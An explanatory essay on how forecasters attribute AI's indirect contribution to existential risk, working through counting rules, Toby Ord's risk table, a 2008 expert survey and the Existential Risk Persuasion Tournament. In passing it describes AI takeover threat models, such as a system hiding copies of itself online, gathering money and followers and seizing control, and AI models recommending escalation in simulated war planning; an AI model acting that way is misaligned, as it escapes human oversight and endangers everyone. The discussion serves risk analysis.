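# Counting AI's indirect contribution in estimates of total existential risk

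## Why one catastrophe can be counted under several causes

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject into academic study in 2002. By 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, had collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related disasters. They note that most such studies assess threats separately, with one figure for nuclear war, another for pandemics and another for artificial intelligence (AI).

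AI fits badly into a list of separate causes because it can contribute to the others. People can use it to design a pathogen, and armies can let it decide when to fire. The deaths would then come from a disease or a bomb, and whether they count as AI risk depends on a rule the forecaster chose, often without writing it down.

### What goes into an estimate

An estimate of existential risk has four components: a probability, a period of time, a definition of the outcome, and a list of causes. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), has the same four components, though its outcome is much milder. The 272 researchers surveyed gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would produce a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The list of causes was a ranking of 24 AI risks,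 and the top-ranked one included help with building chemical or biological weapons. A survey of biosecurity specialists could count the same AI-assisted biological attack as biological risk.

Estimates of existential risk are nearly always subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Beard and colleagues contrast these with frequentist probabilities, which come from counting past events. Counting works tolerably well for asteroid impacts but hardly at all for machines that nobody has built. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but also told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments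 should not base policy on such estimates, though it grants that they have to rank threats somehow. A forecaster who guesses at the total risk must also guess how to divide it among causes, since there is no record of past human extinctions to show how much each cause contributes.

Estimates need a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one, and several large forecasting projects define it as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite one author who requires the death of a quarter of the population and others who would accept a minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths, and they call these thresholds arbitrary. Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ. Extinction alone is too narrow a definition for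 most purposes, as Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, because it leaves out a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

The mix of causes also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, judges that a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity directly, knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic doing so, and links extinction most directly to losing control of a very capable AI. AI's share of the total risk should therefore be larger for extinction than for the death of one person in ten, even if the forecaster's views about AI stay the same.

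Authors can choose their own list of causes. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave the US Department of Homeland Security a list of six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The pandemic entry covers synthetic biology and the AI entry covers AI's "use", so a virus designed with AI could be counted under both. Baum and Barrett sort causes by kind of event. They put AI and biotechnology under technology disasters, nuclear war and bioterrorism under large-scale violence, and pandemics under natural disasters. The same virus could plausibly go into at least two of those groups.

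Some researchers classify catastrophes without a list of hazards. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), sort scenarios by the system that fails, the way the failure spreads and the safeguards that did not hold. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), label a single terrorist attack with an engineered virus "malicious" for its origin, "cascading" for the way it grows, and "vector" for the way it reaches the last survivors. They chose labels that would help a policymaker decide what to do, which seems a better basis than most lists have.

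### How AI adds to other hazards

AI could destroy humanity on its own. The scenario that researchers discuss most is "loss of control", in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. AI's indirect contribution is the risk it adds by making another hazard more likely or worse, which it can do in at least three ways.

One way AI could contribute indirectly to a catastrophe is by helping people make a pathogen. A small group that wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training might succeed because an AI system supplies the missing expertise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts this as AI risk, under malicious use, because AI could both lower the skill an attacker needs and make the pathogen deadlier.

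AI could also start or escalate a war. For example, an early-warning system might misread a radar track, and automated forces might respond before any leader has acted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites tests in which AI models, placed in simulated military planning, tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation. The process could also be slower and involve no decisions by an AI system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes an AI arms race that sours relations between two nuclear powers until a first strike becomes more likely.

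AI can also speed the arrival of another dangerous technology, even if nobody intends harm. One example might be mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on them because immune systems might not stop them. Suppose a laboratory would first make one in 2110 without AI, but in 2060 with it. AI would then add a danger to an estimate of risk up to 2100, but might barely change an estimate with no end date. AI's contribution through this route therefore depends partly on the period the forecaster chose.

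Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call AI in this role a risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that raises existential risk without itself being the catastrophe. AI appears at both ends of their diagram of causes. Present-day systems feed into nuclear, biological and climate risk, while "unaligned AGI", a future general AI with the wrong goals, is a source of catastrophe in its own right. A table with a single column of causes can include only unaligned AGI.

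### Three counting rules

Take the pandemic that a terrorist group starts with a virus it could not have made without AI.

Counting by weapon assigns a catastrophe to whatever killed people, so one caused by a virus counts as biological risk. This rule is easy to apply and puts each death under one heading, at least when only one hazard is involved. It works less well when AI is the attacker. A commenter on the forum post *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right* observes that if a hostile superintelligence wants humanity dead, "the specific method isn't really a limiting factor". It could use a virus or something else, and counting the result as biological risk would hide the reason it happened.

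**Classifying by actor** counts the catastrophe under whoever, or whatever, decided on it. Terrorists released the virus, so it counts as human malice. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the killing of all or nearly all humans this way, first separating out unintentional cases and then dividing intentional ones by who held the intent: states, institutions, individuals or AI. A robotics company that builds bioweapons with its own robots goes under institutions. A world war fought by drones goes under states if it escalates because governments programmed their red lines into the drones.

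Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that their categories overlap unless each scenario goes into the first one that fits. Under that rule, the order of the list matters. AI comes last, so a war that both a government and an AI system intended would count as the government's. If AI came first, more of the risk would be attributed to it, even if nobody's beliefs about the future had changed.

Under the but-for test, something caused the catastrophe if, without it, the catastrophe would not have happened or would have been very unlikely. The group could not have made the virus without AI, so the catastrophe counts as AI risk. But the group also needed modern biotechnology, and there would have been no attack without the group. AI, biotechnology and the group all pass the test, which does not limit a catastrophe to one cause.

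A but-for count also includes very distant causes. In an example Greaves uses for a different purpose, somebody is helped across a road, the delay changes who is later born, and a century on one of the consequences is a permanent totalitarian takeover. The takeover would not have happened without the help. Greaves suggests that one might require the causal chain to be predictable, or to survive small changes in the starting conditions, before saying that one event "brings about" another. A but-for count of AI risk needs some such limit, because otherwise AI could be counted as a cause of any war that came after diplomats used a chatbot.

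Published lists mix these rules. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes biological attacks among six catastrophic AI risks but records the responsible "entity" as humans, so the same risk gets both the but-for label and the actor label. Chin also describes existing ways of categorising such risks as "fairly subjective".

### An example with 100 catastrophes

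Suppose there are 100 possible existential catastrophes, all equally likely, and at most one will happen. In 40 of them, AI systems take over without using any other hazard. In 20, people release a pathogen that they could not have made without AI. Another 10 are nuclear wars that become existential catastrophes only because AI escalates them, and the last 30 involve no AI.

| Catastrophes | Number | By weapon | By actor | But for AI? |
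|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40 | AI | AI | Would not have happened |
| AI-assisted pathogen | 20 | Pandemic | People | Would not have happened |
| AI-escalated nuclear war | 10 | Nuclear war | States | Would not have happened |
| No AI involved | 30 | Other | Other | Would have happened anyway |
| **AI's share** | **100** | **40%** | **40%** | **70%** |

AI's share of the risk is 40% when catastrophes are classified by weapon and 70% under the but-for test, which counts any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. If the total risk were 10%, a forecaster with the same beliefs would attribute 4 percentage points to AI under the first rule and 7 under the second. Under the actor rule, AI's share is 40% if governments ordered the nuclear strikes and 50% if AI systems launched them on their own.

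The weapon and actor rules agree in this example mainly because none of the AI takeovers uses a weapon that would be counted under another cause. If 15 of the 40 takeovers used an engineered virus, AI's share would fall to 25% under the weapon rule and would not change under the actor rule.

Now suppose that a forecaster enters each mixed case under both of its causes. AI gets 70, pandemics 20, nuclear war 10 and everything else 30, so the shares total 130%. Each figure is fair for its cause alone, but adding them double-counts the catastrophes entered under two causes. Mixed cases can also be missed entirely. If an AI specialist leaves the pathogens to the biologists, and the biologists count only those that people could make without AI, then nobody counts 20 of the 100 catastrophes. A forecaster can also split a mixed case between its causes, with tools such as interaction terms and Shapley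 values, but that requires a further rule about how to split it.

### Why separate probabilities do not simply add

The same difficulty arises with probabilities that come from separate questions. For any two events,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Adding the first two terms counts the overlap twice. If the causes are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither likelier nor less likely, the chance of at least one of them is

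$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n).$$

The formula multiplies the chances of escaping each cause and subtracts the product from 1. For three causes at 10%, 5% and 2%, it gives 16.2%, compared with a plain sum of 17%. The correction is larger when the risks are larger. Risks of 60% and 50% add up to an impossible 110%, while the formula gives 80%.

Independence is a poor assumption when AI acts through the other causes. Suppose a forecaster gives AI 10% and pandemics 5%, and 3 percentage points of each figure come from the same AI-assisted pandemics. The total is then 10 + 5 − 3 = 12%. The independence formula gives 14.5%, because it subtracts only the half point of overlap expected by chance. War creates a similar link. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that a war between great powers could push states towards both nuclear and biological weapons.

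Adding the probabilities listed under each cause gives the correct total only when the categories are mutually exclusive. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a forecaster can add the probabilities of extinction if each extinction scenario is assigned to a single cause, with a rule for mixed cases. This doesn't work for global catastrophes, because two can happen in the same century.

### Why funders and governments care about the label

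In principle the label need not matter to anyone with money to spend. Baum and Barrett measure the value of an action $a$ by how far it lowers the probability of global catastrophe, $P_{gc}$, for its cost:

$$ECE(a) = \frac{P_{gc}(*) - P_{gc}(a)}{C(a)}\,X$$

Here $P_{gc}(*)$ is the probability without the action, $C(a)$ is the cost, and $X$ is the severity of the catastrophe, which cancels when one compares two actions. No term stands for a cause. A funder would calculate this figure for every available action and choose the combination that lowers the total risk most within the budget.

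Funders and governments often divide money by cause before looking for actions to fund. A foundation might split $100 million according to how many of the 100 catastrophes it counts under each cause. If it counts by weapon, its AI programme gets $40 million and its pandemic programme gets $20 million. If it uses the but-for test and enters each catastrophe once, the AI programme gets $70 million and the pandemic programme gets nothing, unless some of the 30 cases without AI are pandemics. Neither split looks sensible, and they differ only in how the foundation assigns the same catastrophes to causes.

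The forum post on AI and biological risk called for someone to measure the overlap between the two, so that grantmakers who fund AI safety could judge whether to fund biosecurity too, and people choosing a career could see which field needed them. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a LessWrong post, urged the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to look into safeguards against nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse, because it already funded work on both AI and biosecurity.

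The label matters more for some spending decisions than for others. A stockpile of protective masks works equally well whether or not an AI system helped to design the virus, so its value does not depend on which cause the 20 pathogen cases are counted under. A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping with such a virus is useful only in those 20 cases, and a funder who counts by weapon may never consider paying for it from the pandemic budget.

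## Toby Ord's table of risks in The Precipice

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each major cause of existential risk will bring about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The estimates are in Table 6.1, where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. Michael Aird wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that he knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament compared their results with Ord's estimates.

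| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
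| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| **Total, as Ord reports it** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Ord also has an entry for exploding stars, at 1 in a billion, which is too small to affect any of the sums below.

### How the entries relate to the total

The entries add up to 19.0%. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%. Ord reports 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The gap is small compared with the rounding in the entries, and Ord doesn't present the total as the output of a formula. He called it his "best guess" on episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). AI accounts for 53% of the summed entries and 60% of Ord's reported total, so the choice of denominator changes its share by seven percentage points.

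In his 1 in 6 estimate, Ord already assumes that people will respond to the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He expects the response to come mainly in AI and engineered pandemics, as near misses make the power of both technologies hard to ignore. He did not divide the 1 in 3 among causes, so his estimates do not show whether AI's share would be larger or smaller without the response.

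Ord's caption to the table warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird thought this sounded too precise for such a subject. A commenter on Aird's post suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which would change each estimate by a factor of about 3.2 at most. That could explain the entries at 1 in 1,000 but not those at 1 in 30 or 1 in 50. Even an error of only a factor of 3 would make AI's share of the total very uncertain. If the other entries are right, AI makes up 27% of the sum when its true figure is 1 in 30 and 77% when it is 3 in 10. A different rule for counting AI's indirect contribution would have to change the share a lot to matter more than this uncertainty.

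In an appendix on combining risks, Ord shows that removing a larger risk does more good, relative to removing a smaller one, than their sizes suggest, because removing the smaller risk leaves the larger one in place. For example, independent risks of 90% and 10% combine to 91%. Removing the larger leaves 10% and removing the smaller leaves 90%, so the larger is 81 times as valuable to remove, although it is only nine times as big. The effect is small for the risks in Ord's table. If they are independent, removing AI risk would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, and removing engineered pandemics would lower it to 15.0%. AI risk is therefore 3.2 times as valuable to remove, while its entry in the table is 3 times as large.

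### What the 1 in 10 for AI covers

Ord calls his largest entry "unaligned artificial intelligence". Aird points out that he doesn't seem to say exactly what that means, and lists five kinds of catastrophe that it might include:

- An AI system does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and may plan to seize power.
- A system tries to follow them and makes a catastrophic mistake.
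- A system does what its operators want, but the operators are malicious or hungry for power.
- A system serves the values that humanity believes it has, and these turn out to differ from what people would value after reflection.
- AI with no goals of its own creates danger as a by-product of its normal use, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Aird could not tell which of these Ord had in mind. The 1 in 10 might cover all five. It might cover only some because Ord thought the others negligible, though Aird doubts this, since the table includes a risk as small as 1 in a billion. Or it might leave out some large ones, in which case the table understates the danger from AI.

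If Ord's 10% covers only systems that turn against their operators, how much it would understate the danger depends on the relative size of the five risks. Aird is unsure about by-products such as unstable nuclear strategy, but tentatively thinks that none of the other four is larger than the remaining three combined. If that is right, mistakes, misuse and mistaken values would together add at least another 10 percentage points. Some of that might already be elsewhere in the table, since Ord counts dystopias under "other anthropogenic risks" and a dictator armed with AI could create one.

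In the book's pages on AI, which the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, Ord focuses on a takeover scenario in which a system hides copies of itself across the internet, gathers money and followers, and finally takes control from humanity. He says he focuses on this scenario because he finds it the most plausible. He mentions "other threats too", including people gradually handing over more and more power to AI, and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems. He doesn't say whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

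In the interview, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% is roughly the product of a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. The second number could include a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover. But the first limits the estimate to risks that involve something more intelligent than humanity, and neither a nuclear war set off by a faulty warning system nor a virus that terrorists design with a chatbot's help requires that. If Ord meant this calculation seriously, his 1 in 10 excludes the indirect contribution of AI systems like today's.

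Ord's treatment of weapons fits this reading. He mentions that an AI system could complete a takeover by inventing new weapons or by getting its human followers to use weapons of mass destruction. He discusses these as part of AI risk, because AI has made the decision. But when he discusses pandemics in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he includes the help that language models might give bioterrorists. Where these two entries meet, he appears to count by actor, assigning a plague to AI if an AI system starts it and to pandemics if people start it with AI's help.

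This makes the pandemic entry the one most likely to include AI's indirect contribution. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord where the 1 in 30 comes from, he guessed that small groups who want to kill everyone account for more of it than states do. States have more resources, but techniques that once took a Nobel prizewinner can reach students within a few years, which increases the number of people who could build a dangerous pathogen. Ord said in 2024 that language models speed up this process, which he thought changed only the size of the danger, not its kind. AI-assisted terrorism therefore already fits under an entry in the table, but no one can tell from the 1 in 30 how much lower that entry would be without AI.

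### Whether AI is a risk factor

Ord does have a tool for asking that question, the risk factor, which he defines by comparing two probabilities. Let $X$ be an existential catastrophe, and let $F$ be something that can vary, such as the level of tension between great powers. Then $F$ is a risk factor if

$$P(X \mid F = f_{\max}) > P(X \mid F = f_{\min}),$$

where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest levels that $F$ could reach. To find how much risk it contributes at present, one compares its current level with the lowest:

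$$P(X \mid F = f_{\text{now}}) - P(X \mid F = f_{\min}).$$

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He asked Wiblin and colleagues to imagine a button that made such wars impossible for the next century, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points. His entry for nuclear war is only 0.1%, which he gets from a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. At least 1.6 of the 1.7 points must therefore be in other entries, presumably mostly AI and engineered pandemics, since those are the large entries that rivalry between states could make worse.

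If AI were responsible for all the nuclear war risk in Ord's estimate, counting that risk under AI would raise AI's figure only from 10% to 10.1%. AI could do far more damage by raising tension between great powers, which would make bioweapons programmes or a reckless race to build AI more likely. A table that assigns each catastrophe to its final cause would show almost none of this added risk under war.

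The contributions of individual risk factors do not add up to the total risk, and Ord says they don't have to. Removing any one of several factors might prevent the same catastrophe, so that catastrophe can count toward the contribution of each.

Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he is wary of arguments from "double catastrophes", which require two disasters to coincide. Two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each will occur together only once in 10,000 times, so a combination adds much risk only if the events are strongly linked. He made this point about climate change and natural pandemics, where he saw little sign of such a link. AI and engineered pandemics look different, because the AI helps to cause the pandemic. If AI raised Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics by half, it would add 1.7 percentage points, about as much as he attributes to great-power war.

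Ord's worked examples of risk factors in the interview are war and climate change, not AI. He puts climate change at somewhere between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mostly because it would strain governments that also have to deal with AI and pandemics. In the pages copied in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, the side effect he stresses is protective, since AI might solve other major risks or spot ones that would have caught people unprepared. He plainly describes AI making another entry in his table worse only in the 2024 talk, and he doesn't call it a risk factor there.

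Treating AI as a risk factor would change what its number means. The 1 in 10 in the table is the chance that AI ends humanity's potential, with nothing subtracted for catastrophes that AI prevents. The risk-factor formula takes the total risk in the world as it is and subtracts the total risk in a world with the lowest level of AI, so prevented catastrophes reduce AI's contribution. Suppose AI directly adds 10 percentage points of risk, adds 3 more through pandemics and weapons, and removes 5 by preventing other catastrophes. Its contribution under the formula is 8 points, which is less than its entry in the table even though the 8 includes indirect harm. Someone who wants to count AI's indirect harm also has to decide whether to count its indirect benefits.

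### Nanotechnology and the residual categories

Two of Ord's four largest entries are catch-all categories. According to Aird, "other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen anthropogenic risks" covers risks nobody has thought of. Together the two categories come to 5.3%, more than engineered pandemics and over half as much as AI. Aird was surprised that they were about 20 and 33 times as large as nuclear war, respectively, and guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology account for most of the "other" category.

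Much of the risk in both categories depends on technologies that don't exist yet, and AI could make them arrive sooner. In the pages that *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, Ord warns that general AI may bring "other, unforeseen, risks" even if his arguments about takeover are wrong. He doesn't say whether such a risk would belong in the AI category or the unforeseen one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how the acceleration could happen. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to continue after AI matches human researchers. Once AI does a large part of the world's research, overall research effort should therefore grow much faster than it ever has. They think this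 would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

They treat AI takeover, "highly destructive technologies", the concentration of power, and the permanent entrenchment of one group's values as separate challenges. If AI did cause these dangers to arrive sooner, they would be spread across several rows of Ord's table.

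| Danger that AI could bring forward | Nearest entry in Ord's table |
|---|---|
| New bioweapons | Engineered pandemics |
| Nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's | Nuclear war |
| Machines that build objects atom by atom | Other anthropogenic (nanotechnology) |
| A permanent dictatorship | Other anthropogenic (dystopian scenarios) |
| Swarms of lethal drones the size of insects | No clear entry; perhaps unforeseen |
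| Dangers nobody has anticipated | Unforeseen anthropogenic |

Some risks that AI could create fit more than one entry in Ord's table. Atomically precise manufacturing, which means building things atom by atom, could one day produce mirror bacteria. If AI invented the technology and the bacteria killed everyone, the catastrophe could be counted under AI, nanotechnology or engineered pandemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with present arsenals, but much more likely if an AI-driven industrial boom let states build orders of magnitude more warheads. In that case, Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential might be far too low.

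The authors consider effects of AI beyond inventing weapons. A state about to perfect its missile defences could tempt its rivals to strike first, and a sudden change in the balance of power could lead a declining country to start a war while it still had the advantage. Overall, they expect such rapid progress to considerably raise the annual chance of a global catastrophe for a long time. They add that it could also produce protective technologies, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light for indoor spaces.

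The acceleration matters especially for a table with a hundred-year limit. Ord gives a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the two residual categories are three times as dangerous in a century with such AI as in one without it. Their combined risk, which averages 5.3%, would then be 8% with the AI and 2.7% without it. By the risk-factor formula, AI would contribute 2.7 of the 5.3 percentage points, half of the risk in two entries that do not mention it. The factor of three is invented. At a factor of one, AI would contribute nothing, and if it reduced these risks more than it increased them, its contribution would be negative.

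An older survey treated nanotechnology differently. In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
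| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | 19% |

In the survey, nanotechnology weapons rank equal with AI for extinction and above it for a billion deaths. In Ord's table twelve years later, nanotechnology has no entry of its own and shares 2% with four other dangers. Comparing the two doesn't show how expert opinion changed, because Ord was one person estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, while the survey took the median of a group. It does show how the list of causes affects AI's share. In the survey, AI has 5 of 19 points, or 26%. If a respondent believed that only superintelligent AI could invent nanotechnology weapons, and applied the but-for test, the 5 points for those weapons would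 also count toward AI, raising its share to 10 of 19, or 53%.

The survey's entries for war overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so adding its 4% to the 1% for nuclear wars would double-count. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons could also belong to two entries, although the median for those weapons is higher than the median for all wars. Either respondents expected the weapons to cause extinction outside war, for example through terrorism, or the medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. Sandberg and Bostrom omitted missing answers and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Without nuclear wars, the extinction medians add up to 16.6%, including two small entries for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. This is 2.4 percentage points below the overall 19%, which leaves some room for causes the survey did not list. Several respondents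 suggested a totalitarian world government as one such cause.

The median for war falls from 30% for a billion deaths to 4% for extinction, while the median for AI is 5% for both. The respondents seem to have expected that a superintelligent AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone else too, which is why AI looks much more important at the extinction threshold.

A third way to handle these weapons is to count them as AI risks from the start. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* examines eight weapons technologies that advanced AI could enhance, including bioweapons, nuclear arms, nanoweapons and automated strategic command systems. It treats the harm people do with them as AI misuse. Under that rule, most of the dangers in the table drawn from MacAskill and Moorhouse would move from Ord's other entries to his AI entry.

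### How firm the two largest entries are

AI and engineered pandemics make up 13.3 of the 19 points, and both estimates rest heavily on judgement. Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord why he put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 but the risk from natural ones at only 1 in 10,000. He answered that evolution does not select diseases for killing everybody, whereas a person designing one might aim to do that.

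There is a fairly strong case that 1 in 30 is still too high. If humanity needs around 7,000 survivors to continue, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction. It would have to spread widely before anyone noticed, kill nearly everyone it infected, and reach islands, submarines and remote villages. These requirements may conflict, since a disease that quickly disables its victims gives them less time to spread it. The pathogen's makers could hardly test it on enough people without attracting attention. More people would also be using the same biotechnology to develop vaccines than weapons.

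Ord accepts part of this. In the interview he noted that the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse of civilisation. But his estimate also includes unrecoverable collapse, and he said he had held back "quite a lot" of what he thought the worst cases might be, to avoid giving anyone ideas. That precaution is reasonable, but outsiders can't check an estimate that depends on what he withheld.

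AI could cause an existential catastrophe without killing the last survivors. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would drive humanity extinct. He thought an AI system might well keep people alive, as the most interesting thing within its reach, and that the catastrophe would be their permanent loss of control. A pandemic could not similarly end humanity's potential while leaving billions of people healthy. Part of the gap between 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics therefore reflects the definition of existential catastrophe rather than how deadly AI is.

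Ord's 10% entry for AI combines a 50% chance of superhuman AI this century with a 20% chance of losing control of it, and it could be too high or too low. He supported the 50% partly with surveys of AI researchers, whose predecessors in the 1950s and 1960s were wildly overconfident. More recent progress suggests that he was too cautious. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and if its arrival were certain, the entry would double to 20%. Ord also said that a critic who put AI risk at 2% would not be far from his own view, since both numbers are guesses and both would justify much the same action. But with the other entries unchanged, AI's share of total risk would be 18% if its entry were 2%, compared with 53% at Ord's 10% and 69% at 20%. Cutting engineered pandemics to 1 in 300 while keeping AI at 10% would only raise AI's share from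 53% to 63%.

By the time of Ord's 2024 talk, new developments had affected most of these guesses. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the projected range and scientists had become more confident that the worst warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of funding for nuclear peace work had withdrawn.

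Ord found the picture on AI mixed. The takeover scenario in his book was based on agents that learn to win games, whereas the leading systems of 2024 were language models, which are not inherently agents and have learned a great deal about human values from text. He noted that people could probably build powerful agents from them, as developers have since done. He thought competition among the largest technology companies had made things worse, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He also found the picture on pandemics mixed. Faster vaccines and better ways to clean indoor air lowered the risk, while weak spending on preparedness and AI's help to bioterrorists raised it.

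Ord gave no new probabilities, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none had changed very much. AI could therefore have raised the risk of an engineered pandemic from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20 without changing the table.

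## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table gives one person's estimates, and he did not specify how to classify mixed cases. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people predict, ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated many of the same risks. FRI asked separate questions about AI, nuclear war, natural disasters and total risk. It also wrote a rule for deciding whether nuclear weapons had caused a catastrophe. Readers can therefore test the rule on mixed cases, and compare the individual risks with a total that participants estimated directly instead of adding up.

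### Who took part and how FRI scored them

Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risk, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Williams is almost certainly right, because Hadshar's tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.

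The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. In the comments under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that devotes much money and effort to existential risk. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The group of biological specialists was especially small. Williams counts 14, eight of them graduate students, and only seven of the 14 answered the final survey.

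An ordinary forecasting tournament pays people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, FRI instead used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The highest scores went to those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately. FRI also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants first made individual forecasts, then joined team discussions, where they tried to persuade each other and could revise their numbers.

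Reciprocal scoring does little to make forecasters agree on what a question means. It scores their predictions of other people's answers, so a forecaster who reads "caused by AI" in an unusual way can base her own answer on that reading without lowering her score, as long as she guesses how everyone else will read it. Any agreement about mixed cases had to come from the wording of the questions or from the team discussions.

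### What had to happen for a cause to count

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Neither definition covers an AI takeover that leaves people alive, so the tournament omits some of the risk in Ord's AI entry, however one attributes causes. (FRI asked about a wider range of outcomes in a 2023 follow-up study.) Several teams also thought that an AI would struggle to kill all but 5,000 people. One team, in a document that Hadshar quotes, pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara.

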